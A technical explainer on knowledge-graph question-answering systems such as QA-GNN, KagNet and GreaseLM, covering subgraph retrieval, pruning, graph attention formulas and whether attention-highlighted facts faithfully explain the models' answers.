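# Explaining language-model answers with attention over knowledge-graph subgraphs

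## What these systems explain, and the parts they are made of

Some question-answering systems combine a language model, which is trained on text, with a knowledge graph, a database of simple facts. For each question, the system selects a small part of the graph, runs a neural network over it, and uses the result together with the text to choose an answer. Developers often show users the few facts that received the most weight and present them as the reason for the answer, though they may not be the real reason.

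In *QA-GNN*, Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021) examined a question that mentions crabs and has "salt water" as an answer option. They followed the largest weights inside the network outward from the text, once through the concept *crab* and once through *salt water*. This turned up *sea* and *ocean*, which link the other two concepts but need not appear in the question. Anyone who sees these concepts joined by thick lines will infer that crabs live in the sea and the sea is salt water, so the answer is salt water. That is a good argument for the answer, but the network may not have relied on it. It could have reached "salt water" in other ways, for example because the words "crab" and "salt water" probably appear together in a lot of text.

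### Triples, embeddings and message passing

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of a concept, a relation and a second concept, such as (crab, at location, sea). If you draw each concept as a dot and each fact as a labelled line between two dots, you get a network. The dots are called nodes and the lines are called edges.

The usual graph for everyday questions is ConceptNet. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016) built ConceptNet 5.5 from the crowd-sourced project Open Mind Common Sense, the online dictionary Wiktionary, games designed to collect common knowledge, and several other databases. It has over 21 million edges and over 8 million nodes in many languages, with about 1.5 million of the nodes in English. Its 36 core relations include *IsA*, *UsedFor* and *AtLocation*. Question-answering researchers use a smaller graph. The copy that Yasunaga and colleagues used has 799,273 nodes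 and about 2.5 million edges.

A ConceptNet node usually represents a word or phrase, not a particular meaning of it. The English word "lead", for example, has one general node for several meanings, including the metal and a dog's leash. This makes the graph easy to match against ordinary text, but a chain of facts can reach "lead" through an edge about the metal and continue through an edge about the leash, so the chain can be nonsense even when every edge in it is true.

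The whole graph is too big to use for one question, so the system first extracts a retrieved subgraph for each answer option. Roughly, this subgraph contains the concepts that the question and that option mention, plus the concepts on short paths between them. The system then gives each option a score and chooses the option with the highest score as its answer.

The language model turns the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that represents the text. Texts used in similar ways tend to get similar vectors. Most of the work from 2019 to 2023 used RoBERTa or a similar language model. RoBERTa learned by filling in hidden words and does not write answers as a chatbot does. Researchers train a small classifier on the vector it produces for a question and an answer option. These models are very small by today's standards. QA-GNN has about 360 million parameters, including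 its language model.

The retrieved subgraph goes through a graph encoder, which is a graph neural network. It starts by giving every node a vector, and then it works in rounds. In each round every node receives a message from each of its neighbours, and the sum of these messages changes the node's own vector. After one round the vector for *sea* carries some information about *crab*. After two rounds it also carries information about whatever *crab* is linked to, and so on outward. Researchers call this message passing. In QA-GNN, one round for a node *t* looks like this:

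$$h_t^{\text{new}} = f\Big(\sum_{s} \alpha_{st}\, m_{st}\Big) + h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the node's current vector, $m_{st}$ is the message from node *s* to node *t*, and $f$ is a small neural network. The sum runs over the node's neighbours and the node itself. The explanations come from the attention weight, $\alpha_{st}$.

An attention weight is a number that multiplies one message, so it sets how much that message contributes. The network calculates a score for each edge from the vectors at its two ends, and often from the type of relation too, then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Not every graph network weights messages this way. *KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) averages them, so a node with four neighbours takes a quarter of each message, and it uses attention only later, to weigh whole paths through the graph.

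Suppose *sea* has three neighbours, *crab*, *salt water* and *holiday*, and the network gives them scores of 2, 1 and −1. The standard conversion, called a softmax, raises the constant *e* to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The message from *crab* therefore has the most influence, and *holiday* has very little. If you keep only the nodes and edges with the highest weights, you get the highlighted subgraph, which leaves out *holiday*.

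The last step is to combine the two streams. A joint model is a classifier that scores an answer option from both the text embedding and the graph encoder's output. QA-GNN is trained only on which option was correct. Its training doesn't include which facts would make good reasons, so the attention weights settle at values that help, or at least don't hurt, the model's ability to score the correct option highest.

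### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes two properties one might want in an explanation. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. It is easy to check for one and think you have checked for the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does not depend on the model being right, so a convincing explanation can accompany a wrong answer.

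Suppose a system is asked "Where would you keep a spare blanket?" with the options *linen cupboard*, *oven*, *river* and *garage*. In its training questions, the two-word option was nearly always correct, and the system has learned only that pattern. It picks *linen cupboard*, and the highlighted subgraph shows (blanket, at location, linen cupboard). This explanation is plausible, and the fact in it is true, but it is not faithful, because the system would give the same answer if the fact were deleted from the graph. The explanation "this option has two words" would be faithful but not plausible, because users would not accept it as a reason to look for a blanket there.

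*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it. Judging by the blanket example, this seems right, because an odd explanation at least makes a user suspicious, while a sensible one gives no reason to look further.

Faithfulness is also much harder to measure than plausibility. People can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but they don't see the computation behind it, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about this problem, points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. It describes faithfulness as an open problem.

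### The questions

Most of the experiments use multiple-choice questions from two datasets, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA.

Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) built *CommonsenseQA*, which has five options per question, from ConceptNet. They first removed triples with very general relations, with long or non-English concepts, or with two concepts spelled almost alike, which left 236,208. They then grouped the triples in threes, each group having one source concept and three target concepts that all stand in the same relation to it. In their example, the source is *river*, the relation is *AtLocation*, and the targets are *waterfall*, *bridge* and *valley*. A crowd worker wrote a question about rivers for each target, such that only that target was a correct answer. The waterfall question asks where on a river you could catch water in a cup that you hold upright on a sunny day.

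So each question began with one right option and two wrong ones from the same group. The worker then added two more wrong options, one chosen from the other ConceptNet concepts with the same relation to the source and one made up. Two other workers tried to answer each question, and it stayed in if at least one of them got it right. This left 12,247 questions. People scored 88.9% on them, the best model at the time scored 55.9%, and guessing would score 20%.

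This has a consequence for explanations that is easy to miss. ConceptNet links four of the five options to the source concept by the same relation. The graph connects *river* to *waterfall*, but it connects *river* to *bridge* and *valley* in exactly the same way. A highlighted edge from *river* to *waterfall* therefore can't be what makes *waterfall* the right answer, however natural it looks in a picture. If the graph does help, the help has to come from somewhere else, such as facts about cups or falling water. (The workers also never saw the relation, and often wrote questions about something else. One question that came from *AtLocation* asks what audiences clap for.)

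OpenBookQA, introduced in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018), has four options per question. Its questions are based on 1,326 elementary science facts written as sentences, not on ConceptNet. A worker saw one fact, thought of a second piece of common knowledge, and wrote a question that needed both. One question is which of four objects would let the most heat through. The answer is a steel spoon, because metal conducts heat and steel is a metal. A question stayed in the dataset only if two simple programs, one based on text search and one on word association, got it wrong and at least four out of five new workers got it right. The dataset has 5,957 questions, and people answer about 92% of them correctly.

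Shortcuts remained even after this filtering. Mihaylov and colleagues trained some deliberately simple models, including one that chooses whichever option looks most like a right answer, without using the question. Models of this sort reached 48% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The two-word trick in the blanket example is invented, but real models can score well for reasons unrelated to the question.

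The correct answers to the official CommonsenseQA test are not public, so Lin and colleagues set aside 1,241 of the training questions as their own test. Later researchers kept using this "in-house" split.

### How models do without a graph

Current general models answer multiple-choice questions directly from the text, without a knowledge graph. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of these models on 10,938 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from ten fields. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna scored highest, at 80.9%, and Jev, a model built only to pick among options, scored 78.4%. These totals include specialist questions from medicine, finance and law, so they can't be compared with the CommonsenseQA scores above.

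The case for adding a graph was already getting weaker in 2023. In *LMExplainer*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a general language model, on CommonsenseQA without a graph and got 78.24% on the in-house test. Their system, which adds a ConceptNet subgraph, got 77.36% with the same Llama model and 77.31% with RoBERTa. On the development questions, the graph improved Llama's score by just over one percentage point, so it probably made little difference overall.

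High scores on tests like these are also weaker evidence of common sense than they look. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared 23 models on four other multiple-choice commonsense tests and on eight tasks that should need the same skills. The test scores consistently predicted performance on only a few of the tasks. The four tests did not include CommonsenseQA or OpenBookQA, though it would be a bit surprising if the results for these two were very different.

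So accuracy is probably not much of a reason to attach a ConceptNet subgraph to a language model today, at least for questions like these. Developers' other reason was that the graph makes the answer explainable, but better scores don't show whether it does.

### From KagNet to generative models

The claim that attention makes these systems interpretable was there from the beginning. KagNet (2019) retrieved a subgraph for each question and option, encoded the paths between question and answer concepts, and used attention to weight the paths and concept pairs. It raised accuracy on the official CommonsenseQA test from BERT's 56.7% to 58.9%, and Lin and colleagues wrote that its attention scores made it "transparent and interpretable". MHGRN, introduced in *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering* (2020), combined this path-based approach with message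 passing. QA-GNN (2021) added the question to the graph as a node and reached 73.4% on the in-house CommonsenseQA test, against 68.7% for RoBERTa alone. *GreaseLM* (2022) mixes the text and the graph repeatedly in the model's upper layers instead of combining them only at the end. LMExplainer (2023) passes the concepts with the most attention to a language model, which writes the explanation in sentences. Since then, much of the interest has moved to generative models, which take the retrieved facts as part of their input and write the answer themselves.

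## Retrieving and pruning the subgraph for a question

Systems from KagNet to LMExplainer retrieve the subgraph in much the same way. They match words in the question and the answer option to concepts in ConceptNet, then search for short paths between those concepts. QA-GNN and LMExplainer also score each concept for relevance and keep only the highest-scoring ones.

### Matching words to concepts

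Researchers call the matching step entity linking. In the simplest version, the system looks up every run of consecutive words in the list of concept names. Lin and colleagues' example question, "Sitting too close to watch tv can cause what sort of pain?", produces *sitting*, *close*, *watch tv*, *watch*, *tv*, *sort* and *pain*. Most of these are useful, but *sort* is irrelevant, and *close* could just as well be the verb in "close the door". Lin and colleagues added a few rules, such as matching words by their dictionary form and skipping very common words, and left the remaining noise to later stages. Three years later, *Dynamic Relevance Graph Network for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering* (2022) still relied on exact matches with some normalization.

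Using the matcher, Lin and colleagues found more than one concept in over 98% of question-option pairs. When an important concept is missing, though, the later stages have little information to use. The system in *I Know What You Asked* (2020) first converts the question into a graph of its meaning. For "What can help you with an illness?", the conversion dropped *illness*, which may have left too little information to find a useful subgraph.

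Matching also ignores how the words in a question relate to each other. The answer to the CommonsenseQA question "Where would I not want a fox?" is *hen house*, but a matcher that skips common words finds the same concepts with or without "not". Lin and colleagues list negation among the problems that KagNet handles badly, and they attribute this to the matching step.

### Collecting the concepts in between

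The ideal subgraph is the smallest connected piece of ConceptNet that contains all the matched concepts, but finding it is computationally hard, and Lin and colleagues judged it impractical on a graph this large and incomplete. They instead collected all paths of up to three edges (hops) between a question concept and an option concept. *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering* reduced the limit to two hops but allowed paths between any two matched concepts, and QA-GNN and LMExplainer copied this approach.

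If paths are limited to two hops, a concept that the text doesn't mention enters the subgraph only if it is a neighbour of at least two concepts that the text does mention. *Sea* enters the subgraph for the crab question because it is next to both *crab* and *salt water*. If both neighbours come from the question itself, the concept enters the subgraph for every option. The options' subgraphs therefore overlap, and the shared part on its own gives no reason to choose one option over another.

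The maximum number of hops matters a lot because the number of paths grows quickly with it. For CommonsenseQA, *Coarse-to-Careful* (2021) counted an average of one path per question-option pair at a maximum of one hop, 32 at two and 321 at three, after filtering out weak paths. Without the filter, there were 845 at three. Yasunaga and colleagues found that three hops would bring in over 400 nodes on average.

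One hop is too few for many questions. In the OpenBookQA question about the steel spoon, *metal* is what connects steel to conducting heat, and a one-hop search would miss it unless the question happened to mention metal. Two hops is a reasonable compromise, but it is a compromise, and some useful chains are longer. There is some evidence that longer chains bring more noise than help. In *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning*, accuracy rose as the graph encoder followed paths of up to three hops, then fell at four. That experiment varied how far the encoder looked, though, and not how much the system retrieved. (Later experiments also found that the concepts named in the question and option can be enough without any in between.)

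Edge labels lose detail too. Researchers usually merge ConceptNet's 42 relation types into 17 before searching it, so that each type has more edges. For example, *Synonym* and *SimilarTo* both become *RelatedTo*, and *HasPrerequisite* becomes *HasSubevent*. An explanation built from this graph can't show whether one event is part of another or has to come before it.

### Scoring the concepts and keeping the best

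Many of the concepts that this search turns up are useless. In one subgraph, Yasunaga and colleagues point to *holiday* and *river bank*, which are off-topic, and *human* and *place*, which are too general to help. QA-GNN therefore gives each concept a relevance score:

$$\rho_v = f_{\text{head}}\big(f_{\text{enc}}([\text{text}(z);\ \text{text}(v)])\big)$$

Here text(*z*) is the question followed by the answer option, and text(*v*) is the name of the concept. The language model's encoder, $f_{\text{enc}}$, turns the two joined texts into a vector, and $f_{\text{head}}$ turns that vector into the score, which is roughly the language model's probability for the concept's name given the question and option.

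QA-GNN sets the maximum number of hops, k, to 2 and keeps the 200 highest-scoring nodes. Chen and colleagues use the same settings in LMExplainer. QA-GNN's graph encoder also uses the node scores, among other inputs, to calculate its attention weights.

Scoring raised accuracy on the CommonsenseQA development set from 75.56% to 76.54%, or about 12 more correct answers out of 1,221. Yasunaga and colleagues report a spread of only about 0.2 points between their own runs, so the gain may well be real. But the trained QA-GNN model they released scores 77.07% on the same questions, while Chen and colleagues got 74.94% when they ran QA-GNN themselves, a difference about twice as large as the gain from scoring.

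It isn't clear that pruning nodes contributed to the gain. When Yasunaga and colleagues hid the score from the attention weights, accuracy was 75.56%, the same as with no scoring. If the system was still pruning in that test, pruning alone added nothing. If the two figures come from a single run, however, they don't separate the score's effect on pruning from its effect on attention. A single score per node seems to be enough. Replacing it with a whole vector from the language model gave 76.31%, and using both gave 76.52%.

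Scoring helped more on questions with many concepts, as these results on the in-house test show:

| System | Accuracy, 10 or fewer concepts | Accuracy, more than 10 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 68.4% | 70.0% |
| MHGRN | 71.5% | 70.1% |
| QA-GNN without relevance scores | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| QA-GNN with relevance scores | 73.4% | 73.5% |

On the questions with more concepts, MHGRN, which doesn't prune, gained almost nothing over RoBERTa. Scoring raised QA-GNN's accuracy by 2.0 points on these questions, from 71.5% to 73.5%, and by 0.6 points on the others. This is what you would expect if irrelevant nodes do harm and larger subgraphs contain more of them. But even with scoring, the graph added less to RoBERTa on these questions (3.5 points) than on the others (5.0 points).

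The limit of 200 nodes removed nothing from most subgraphs for questions with ten or fewer concepts. These subgraphs had 90 nodes on average, so fewer than half of them can have reached the limit. A lower limit would make the encoder faster and the picture less cluttered, but it would also remove more of the concepts that connect the others.

### Who decides what is relevant

Developers can also judge relevance from the graph itself. KagNet uses TransE, which learns vectors for the graph's concepts and relations, to estimate how credible each triple is. A path's score is the product of its triples' scores, and KagNet drops paths that score below 0.15. A path of two triples scoring 0.5 each is kept, with a score of 0.25, but a path of three is dropped, with a score of 0.125. This pruning removed about a third of the paths and raised development accuracy from 59.96% to 62.35%, a larger gain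 than QA-GNN's scoring produced. The method has the advantage of scoring facts and not just concepts, but the scores don't depend on the question, so a path about the wrong sense of *close* is kept if its triples are credible enough.

QA-GNN's score has the opposite weakness. The language model computes it from the question and the concept's name, without the concept's edges, so a concept that seems irrelevant can score low even when it is the only link between two important ones.

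*JointLK* (2021) prunes the subgraph inside the joint model. At each layer, the model calculates attention from the text to the nodes and keeps a fixed share of them, choosing those with the highest values. If the share is 0.8, a subgraph of 100 nodes shrinks to 80 after one layer and 64 after two. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Graphs (GraphRAG)* (2025), a survey, classes this as dynamic pruning, as opposed to pruning once at the start. The advantage is that the model learns which nodes to keep while it learns to answer questions. But a node removed at an early layer can't appear in an explanation based on the final layer, even if it affected its neighbours before it was removed.

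### How retrieval limits the explanation

The system can't highlight a fact that it never retrieved. If the real reason for an answer is three hops away, or depends on a concept that the matcher missed, the highlighted subgraph will show something else. The omission won't be visible, because attention weights always add up to one and some edge always gets the highest weight.

The language model also influences the subgraph before the graph encoder starts. Chen and colleagues see this as a strength, writing that pruning captures the language model's "capabilities, preferences, and potential biases" and makes them transparent. The surviving concepts do show which names the language model associates with the text, but the model's influence also means that the graph isn't an independent check on it. If RoBERTa strongly associates an option with certain concepts, those concepts are more likely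 to survive, and the user then sees a graph that appears to confirm RoBERTa's choice.

Pruning can still leave irrelevant concepts in the subgraph. Chen and colleagues show a case in which LMExplainer was asked what parents tell a child to do on the weekend and wrongly answered *clean room*. The top-ranked concepts included *subway* and *mentors*, which pruning had not removed.

### Wrong options get paths too

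The system builds each subgraph around an answer option, so it looks for connections between the question and that option, and usually finds some, whether or not the option is right.

Take a question that Lin and colleagues quote, "Where do adults use glue sticks?" The right answer is *office*, and the wrong options include *classroom* and *desk drawer*. Given how Talmor and colleagues built the dataset, ConceptNet probably places glue sticks in all three. Suppose it also links *worker* to both *adult* and *office*, and *teacher* to both *adult* and *classroom*. The two subgraphs then contain these paths:

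- For *office*: glue stick – office, and adult – worker – office.
- For *classroom*: glue stick – classroom, and adult – teacher – classroom.

If the system answers *office*, the user sees that offices have glue sticks and that adults work there. If it answers *classroom*, the user sees that classrooms have glue sticks and that teachers, who are adults, work there. Every edge is true in both cases, and the two explanations are about equally convincing. *Classroom* is the worse answer because children use most of the glue sticks there, but neither subgraph contains that fact. Pruning probably won't help, because the language model scores *teacher* with the word "classroom" already in its input.

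The path counts in *Coarse-to-Careful* suggest that this is normal. Its totals match five options for each of the 9,741 training questions, so four-fifths of the pairs behind the average of 32 paths involve a wrong option. If only the right options had paths, each would need about 160 of them. Lin and colleagues likewise found "very few" pairs of concepts with no path between them at three hops. (When there is none, KagNet fills the space with a random vector.)

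Correct options might still have more paths than incorrect ones, or shorter ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that short, dense connections could be a sign of a plausible answer. In that case, the graph could improve accuracy through the number of connections, while a user reading the explanation looks at what a single connection means.

Paths to wrong options can also cause errors. In *I Know What You Asked*, some failures occurred when a wrong option had the same relation to the question as the right one. The model used the wrong option's paths and chose it as the answer.

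### Which stage fails

Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, measured failures at each stage of a different kind of system, GNN-RAG. It answers factual questions from Freebase, a large database of facts about people, places and other things. A language model writes the final answer from what the graph network finds. The questions don't come with answer options, so linking is harder. On unchanged questions, the linker found at least one correct starting concept for 57.4% of the questions in the ComplexWebQuestions dataset and 68.3% in WebQSP.

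Kumar and Mishra then used a language model to reword the 3,531 ComplexWebQuestions test questions without changing the answers, for example by reversing the order of the reasoning steps. The system answered only 24 of the reworded questions correctly. For 919, the right answer was missing from the retrieved subgraph. For the other 2,588, the answer was in the subgraph but the system failed to reach it, which Kumar and Mishra attribute to missing paths.

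To find the cause, they gave the system the reworded questions with the original subgraphs. Accuracy was 52.76%, close to the 52.9% on the original questions. When the system retrieved new subgraphs for the reworded questions, accuracy was 0.68%. By this count, retrieval accounts for 52.08 of the 52.22 points lost, and the graph network accounts for almost none.

Linking probably accounts for some of those points. In another test, Kumar and Mishra replaced only the words for relations with synonyms. The retrieved subgraph stayed essentially the same, but accuracy still fell to 20.31%. They attribute the drop to the difference between subgraphs that start from known correct concepts and those that start from the linker's guesses, so the comparison seems to change the starting concepts as well as the wording.

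The collapse may also be specific to how GNN-RAG searches Freebase, where it ranks nodes by how easily a random walk from the starting concepts reaches them. On MetaQA, a set of film questions, the system instead expands outward from the starting concept, and the same kind of rewording lowered performance by only 6.9 points. QA-GNN's two-hop search is closer to this expansion than to the random-walk ranking.

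With multiple-choice questions, the answer is usually in the subgraph from the start because the matcher takes it from the option's text. The path that would justify the answer can still be missing. If the language model picks the right option anyway, the user will see whatever other path the system found.

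## Combining the subgraph with the language model's embeddings

For each answer option, the system now has a piece of text and a retrieved subgraph, which it must combine into one score. QA-GNN adds the text to the graph as an extra node, so that messages can pass between the text and the concepts as they do between two concepts. This section describes QA-GNN's design in detail because GreaseLM and LMExplainer both reuse most of its graph encoder.

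### Adding the text to the graph

The extra node, called the context node, stands for the question followed by one answer option. Yasunaga and colleagues link it to every concept in the text. For the crab question with the option "salt water", the context node has edges to *crab* and *salt water* but not to *sea*, which isn't in the text. These edges have two relation types of their own, one for concepts from the question and one for concepts from the option.

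Each node also has one of four types: context node, question concept, option concept, or other (such as *sea*). ConceptNet has the same *crab* node whether the word comes from the question or from an option, so the types help the encoder distinguish the question end of a path from the proposed answer end.

Every node then needs a starting vector. The context node starts with the language model's embedding of the text. The concept nodes start with vectors from MHGRN, which ran a language model over all the triples in ConceptNet and pooled the results for each concept, so even before any messages pass, the graph side contains some of what a language model learned from text. QA-GNN shrinks all these vectors to 200 numbers each.

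### What one node sends to another

In each round, a node *s* sends this message to its neighbour *t*:

$$m_{st} = f_m(h_s,\ u_s,\ r_{st})$$

Here $h_s$ is the sender's current vector, $u_s$ is a vector for its type, and $r_{st}$ is a vector for the edge. A small network computes $r_{st}$ from the relation and the types of both nodes. The linear transformation $f_m$ turns the 500 numbers in these three vectors into 200.

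The message from *crab* to *sea* thus depends on the concept *crab*, on the fact that it comes from the question, and on the relation *AtLocation*. It depends on *sea* only through its type. If ConceptNet also places crabs at the beach, and *beach* isn't in the text either, *crab* sends *beach* the same message, and only the attention weights can distinguish the two.

### Calculating the attention weight

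The weight starts from two more vectors, a query for the sender and a key for the receiver:

$$q_s = f_q(h_s,\ u_s,\ \rho_s), \qquad k_t = f_k(h_t,\ u_t,\ \rho_t,\ r_{st}), \qquad \gamma_{st} = \frac{q_s \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{200}}$$

The functions $f_q$ and $f_k$ are linear transformations, and $\rho$ is now a vector made from the node's relevance score. QA-GNN computes the edge's score, $\gamma_{st}$, by taking the dot product of the query and the key and dividing it by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, about 14.1. The division keeps the scores from becoming very large just because the vectors have many entries.

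Suppose *sea* has two neighbours, *crab* with a score of 1.0 and *salt water* with a score of 2.0, and its message to itself has a score of 0.0. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.245 for *crab*, 0.665 for *salt water* and 0.090 for *sea* itself.

Now suppose that messages have only two numbers instead of 200, and that *crab* sends (1, 0), *salt water* sends (0, 1) and *sea* sends itself (1, 1). The weighted sum is

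$$0.245\,(1, 0) + 0.665\,(0, 1) + 0.090\,(1, 1) = (0.335,\ 0.755)$$

QA-GNN passes this sum through a small two-layer network and adds the result to the old vector for *sea*. If the old vector was (0.5, 0.5) and the network left the sum unchanged, the new vector would be (0.835, 1.255). Researchers call this use of the old vector a residual connection, because a node keeps its starting vector throughout and each round adds a correction.

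QA-GNN does this in five layers, each with its own parameters. In the crab example, information can travel from the context node to *crab*, *sea*, *salt water* and back to the context node in four layers. Yasunaga and colleagues suggest that five layers work well because they allow one more hop among the concepts. On the development questions, both fewer and more layers gave lower accuracy.

### Which edges share the weight

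In the example above, the weights of the three messages arriving at *sea* add up to one. Normalizing the weights over a node's incoming messages is standard. The documentation of DGL, a software library for graph neural networks, defines the softmax for graph attention networks over a node's incoming edges, and Chen and colleagues define it the same way for LMExplainer.

The formula that Yasunaga and colleagues published for QA-GNN is different:

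$$\alpha_{st} = \frac{e^{\gamma_{st}}}{Z_s}, \qquad Z_s = \sum_{j} e^{\gamma_{sj}}$$

The total $Z_s$ is a sum over every node *j* to which the sender *s* sends a message, including *s* itself, so the weights on the edges leaving a node add up to one. For example, the weights on all the edges leaving *crab* add up to one, but the weights on the edges arriving at *sea* can add up to more or less than one.

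This can reverse the order of two edges. Keep the scores from before, 1.0 from *crab* to *sea* and 2.0 from *salt water* to *sea*. Suppose *crab* sends messages to only two other nodes, the context node and itself, each with a score of 0.0, while *salt water* sends to nine other nodes, each with a score of 2.0. Then the weights on the two edges into *sea* are:

| Edge | Score | Weight if incoming edges share the total | Weight if outgoing edges share the total |
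|---|---|---|---|
| *crab* to *sea* | 1.0 | 0.245 | 0.576 |
| *salt water* to *sea* | 2.0 | 0.665 | 0.100 |

With the same scores, a user would see a thick line from *salt water* and a thin one from *crab* under the standard definition, but the reverse under QA-GNN's published formula.

The choice matters most for concepts with many neighbours. If *human* has a hundred edges, the published formula gives each edge about 1% of the concept's total weight on average. This weakens the influence of *human*, which is usually too general to help. Under the standard definition, *human* could have a weight close to one at every neighbour.

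The choice of formula also affects which weights can be compared. QA-GNN's explanations follow the weights outward from the context node. This makes sense under the published formula, which normalizes the weights of all edges leaving that node together. The standard definition instead normalizes each of those weights with the weights of the other edges entering the same concept. If all scores were equal, a concept connected only to the context node would give that node a weight of 0.5 (the other half goes to the concept's message to itself), while a concept with nine further neighbours would give it 0.09. The first concept would look much more important to the question only because it has fewer connections.

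QA-GNN's published formula is probably deliberate. In an ordinary transformer such as RoBERTa, the weights for each query add up to one across the keys. QA-GNN computes the query from the sender and the keys from the receivers, so summing over receivers follows the same pattern. The intention is less clear for GreaseLM, which all five QA-GNN researchers helped to develop. *GreaseLM* describes the model's graph encoder as a simplification of QA-GNN's, and the encoder also computes the query from the sender, but the printed formula sums over the receiver's neighbours. Developers who want to visualise either model's weights should first check in the code which edges' weights add up to one.

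Another option is to normalize the scores across all the edges in the graph, as the model in *Learning Contextualized Knowledge Structures for Commonsense Reasoning* (2020) does. Edges with low scores then get weights close to zero wherever they are. The weights of any two edges can be compared directly, but a node whose edges all have low scores receives almost no information from its neighbours.

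### From the graph to an answer

After the fifth round, QA-GNN calculates the probability of answer option *a* for question *q* from three vectors:

$$p(a \mid q) \propto \exp\big(\text{MLP}(z^{\text{LM}},\ z^{\text{GNN}},\ g)\big)$$

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that outputs a single number. Its three inputs are $z^{\text{LM}}$, the language model's embedding of the question and option; $z^{\text{GNN}}$, the context node's final vector; and $g$, a single vector pooled from the final vectors of all the concepts in the subgraph. QA-GNN repeats the calculation for each option and scales the results into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the language model and the graph encoder together to raise the probability of the correct option.

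The text embedding goes to the final network without passing through the graph. If that network learned to ignore its other two inputs, the system would be an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa with a graph encoder that had no effect on its answers. The system would still calculate attention weights for every question, and they could still be drawn.

The second input contains a lot of text too, because of the residual connection. Writing $\Delta_\ell$ for the correction that layer $\ell$ adds,

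$$z^{\text{GNN}} = h_z^{(0)} + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \Delta_3 + \Delta_4 + \Delta_5$$

where $h_z^{(0)}$ is just the text embedding shrunk to 200 numbers. Even the pooled vector $g$ isn't purely about the graph, since the context node has been sending messages to the concepts all along. None of the three inputs contains only the graph's contribution.

The edges with the most weight could lead to the system's answer even if the graph made that answer slightly less likely. Suppose the final network simply added a score from the text to a score from the graph. If "salt water" scored 3.0 from the text and 0.2 from the graph, and a second option, "desert", scored 1.0 and 0.4, the totals would be 3.2 and 1.4. The system would answer "salt water" with a probability of about 86%, compared with 88% from the text alone. The edges with the most weight could still run from *crab* through *sea* to *salt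 water*. The real network isn't a simple sum, but nothing in its design or training rules out a case like this.

In LMExplainer, Chen and colleagues also use the final layer's attention weights to compute the answer score, alongside the text embedding and the node vectors. The weights can then affect the answer both by scaling messages and as direct inputs to the final network. This doesn't make them easier to interpret, because that network could learn to treat a high weight on some edge as evidence against an option.

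### Why use a graph network at all

Yasunaga and colleagues base part of their case for the graph encoder on a small experiment with logical queries. They trained QA-GNN to answer queries over FB15k, a set of Freebase facts. One example asks for the presidents of European countries that have not held the World Cup. QA-GNN had a correct answer among its top three guesses 40% of the time, compared with 15% for a language model alone.

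This is decent evidence that such an encoder can use a graph when the task requires it. But the answers to those queries depend on particular facts in the graph, and the language model has no other good way to find them. RoBERTa can often answer a CommonsenseQA question correctly from the text alone, so there is much less pressure in training to use the graph.

### Other ways to join text and graph

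In **KagNet**, which has no context node, Lin and colleagues first combine each concept's vector with its neighbours' vectors, ignoring the relation labels. They then pass each path from a question concept to an option concept through an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sequence one item at a time. Each item is a whole triple, including its relation, so the path from *crab* to *salt water* through *sea* has two items.

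KagNet then uses attention twice, first to weigh the paths between each pair of concepts and then to weigh the pairs. This produces a single graph vector, and KagNet computes the answer score from this vector alone. The vector has two parts for each pair of concepts. One summarizes the paths, and the other is computed from the text embedding and the two concepts' vectors, without any path. The final network could therefore rely on the second part and ignore the paths.

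**MHGRN** sends messages along whole paths in a single layer. In QA-GNN, information from *crab* takes two rounds to reach *salt water*, and on the way it mixes with everything else that arrives at *sea*. In MHGRN, it arrives as a separate term:

$$\alpha \cdot W_{r_2} W_{r_1}\, x_{\text{crab}}$$

Here $x_{\text{crab}}$ is the vector for *crab*, $W_{r_1}$ and $W_{r_2}$ are learned matrices for the two relations on the path, and $\alpha$ is the path's attention weight before normalization. According to *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, this combines the interpretability of path-based models with the efficiency of message passing. The efficiency claim is well founded, since MHGRN's computation time grows linearly with path length, while KagNet's grows exponentially.

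The interpretability claim is weaker than it seems, because *sea* doesn't appear in the term above or affect the weight $\alpha$. MHGRN calculates the weight from the text, the sequence of relations, and the types of the nodes at the two ends. If ConceptNet also had a path from *crab* through *beach* to *salt water* with the same two relations, both paths would contribute the same message with the same weight within a layer. The middle concept matters only because it makes the path exist, although a person would probably find it the most informative part.

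Giving every possible sequence of relations its own weight would take far too many parameters, so MHGRN builds each weight from scores for single relations and for pairs of consecutive relations. The pair scores are meant to reduce the weight of sequences that make little sense, such as *AtLocation* followed by *CapableOf*. For example, a crab is found at the sea and the sea is capable of making waves, but you learn nothing about crabs from this. MHGRN then pools the vectors of the option's concepts and combines the result with the text embedding to score the option, so here too the text directly affects the score.

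**GreaseLM** lets the language model and the graph encoder exchange information repeatedly. QA-GNN instead compresses the text into one vector before the graph encoder starts, and the language model doesn't revise that vector in response to the graph. GreaseLM adds a token to the start of the text and a node to the graph, and links the node to the concepts the text mentions. The lower layers of the language model run as usual. In each upper layer, the language model updates the tokens, the graph encoder updates the nodes, and then a small network mixes the vectors of the added token and the added node.

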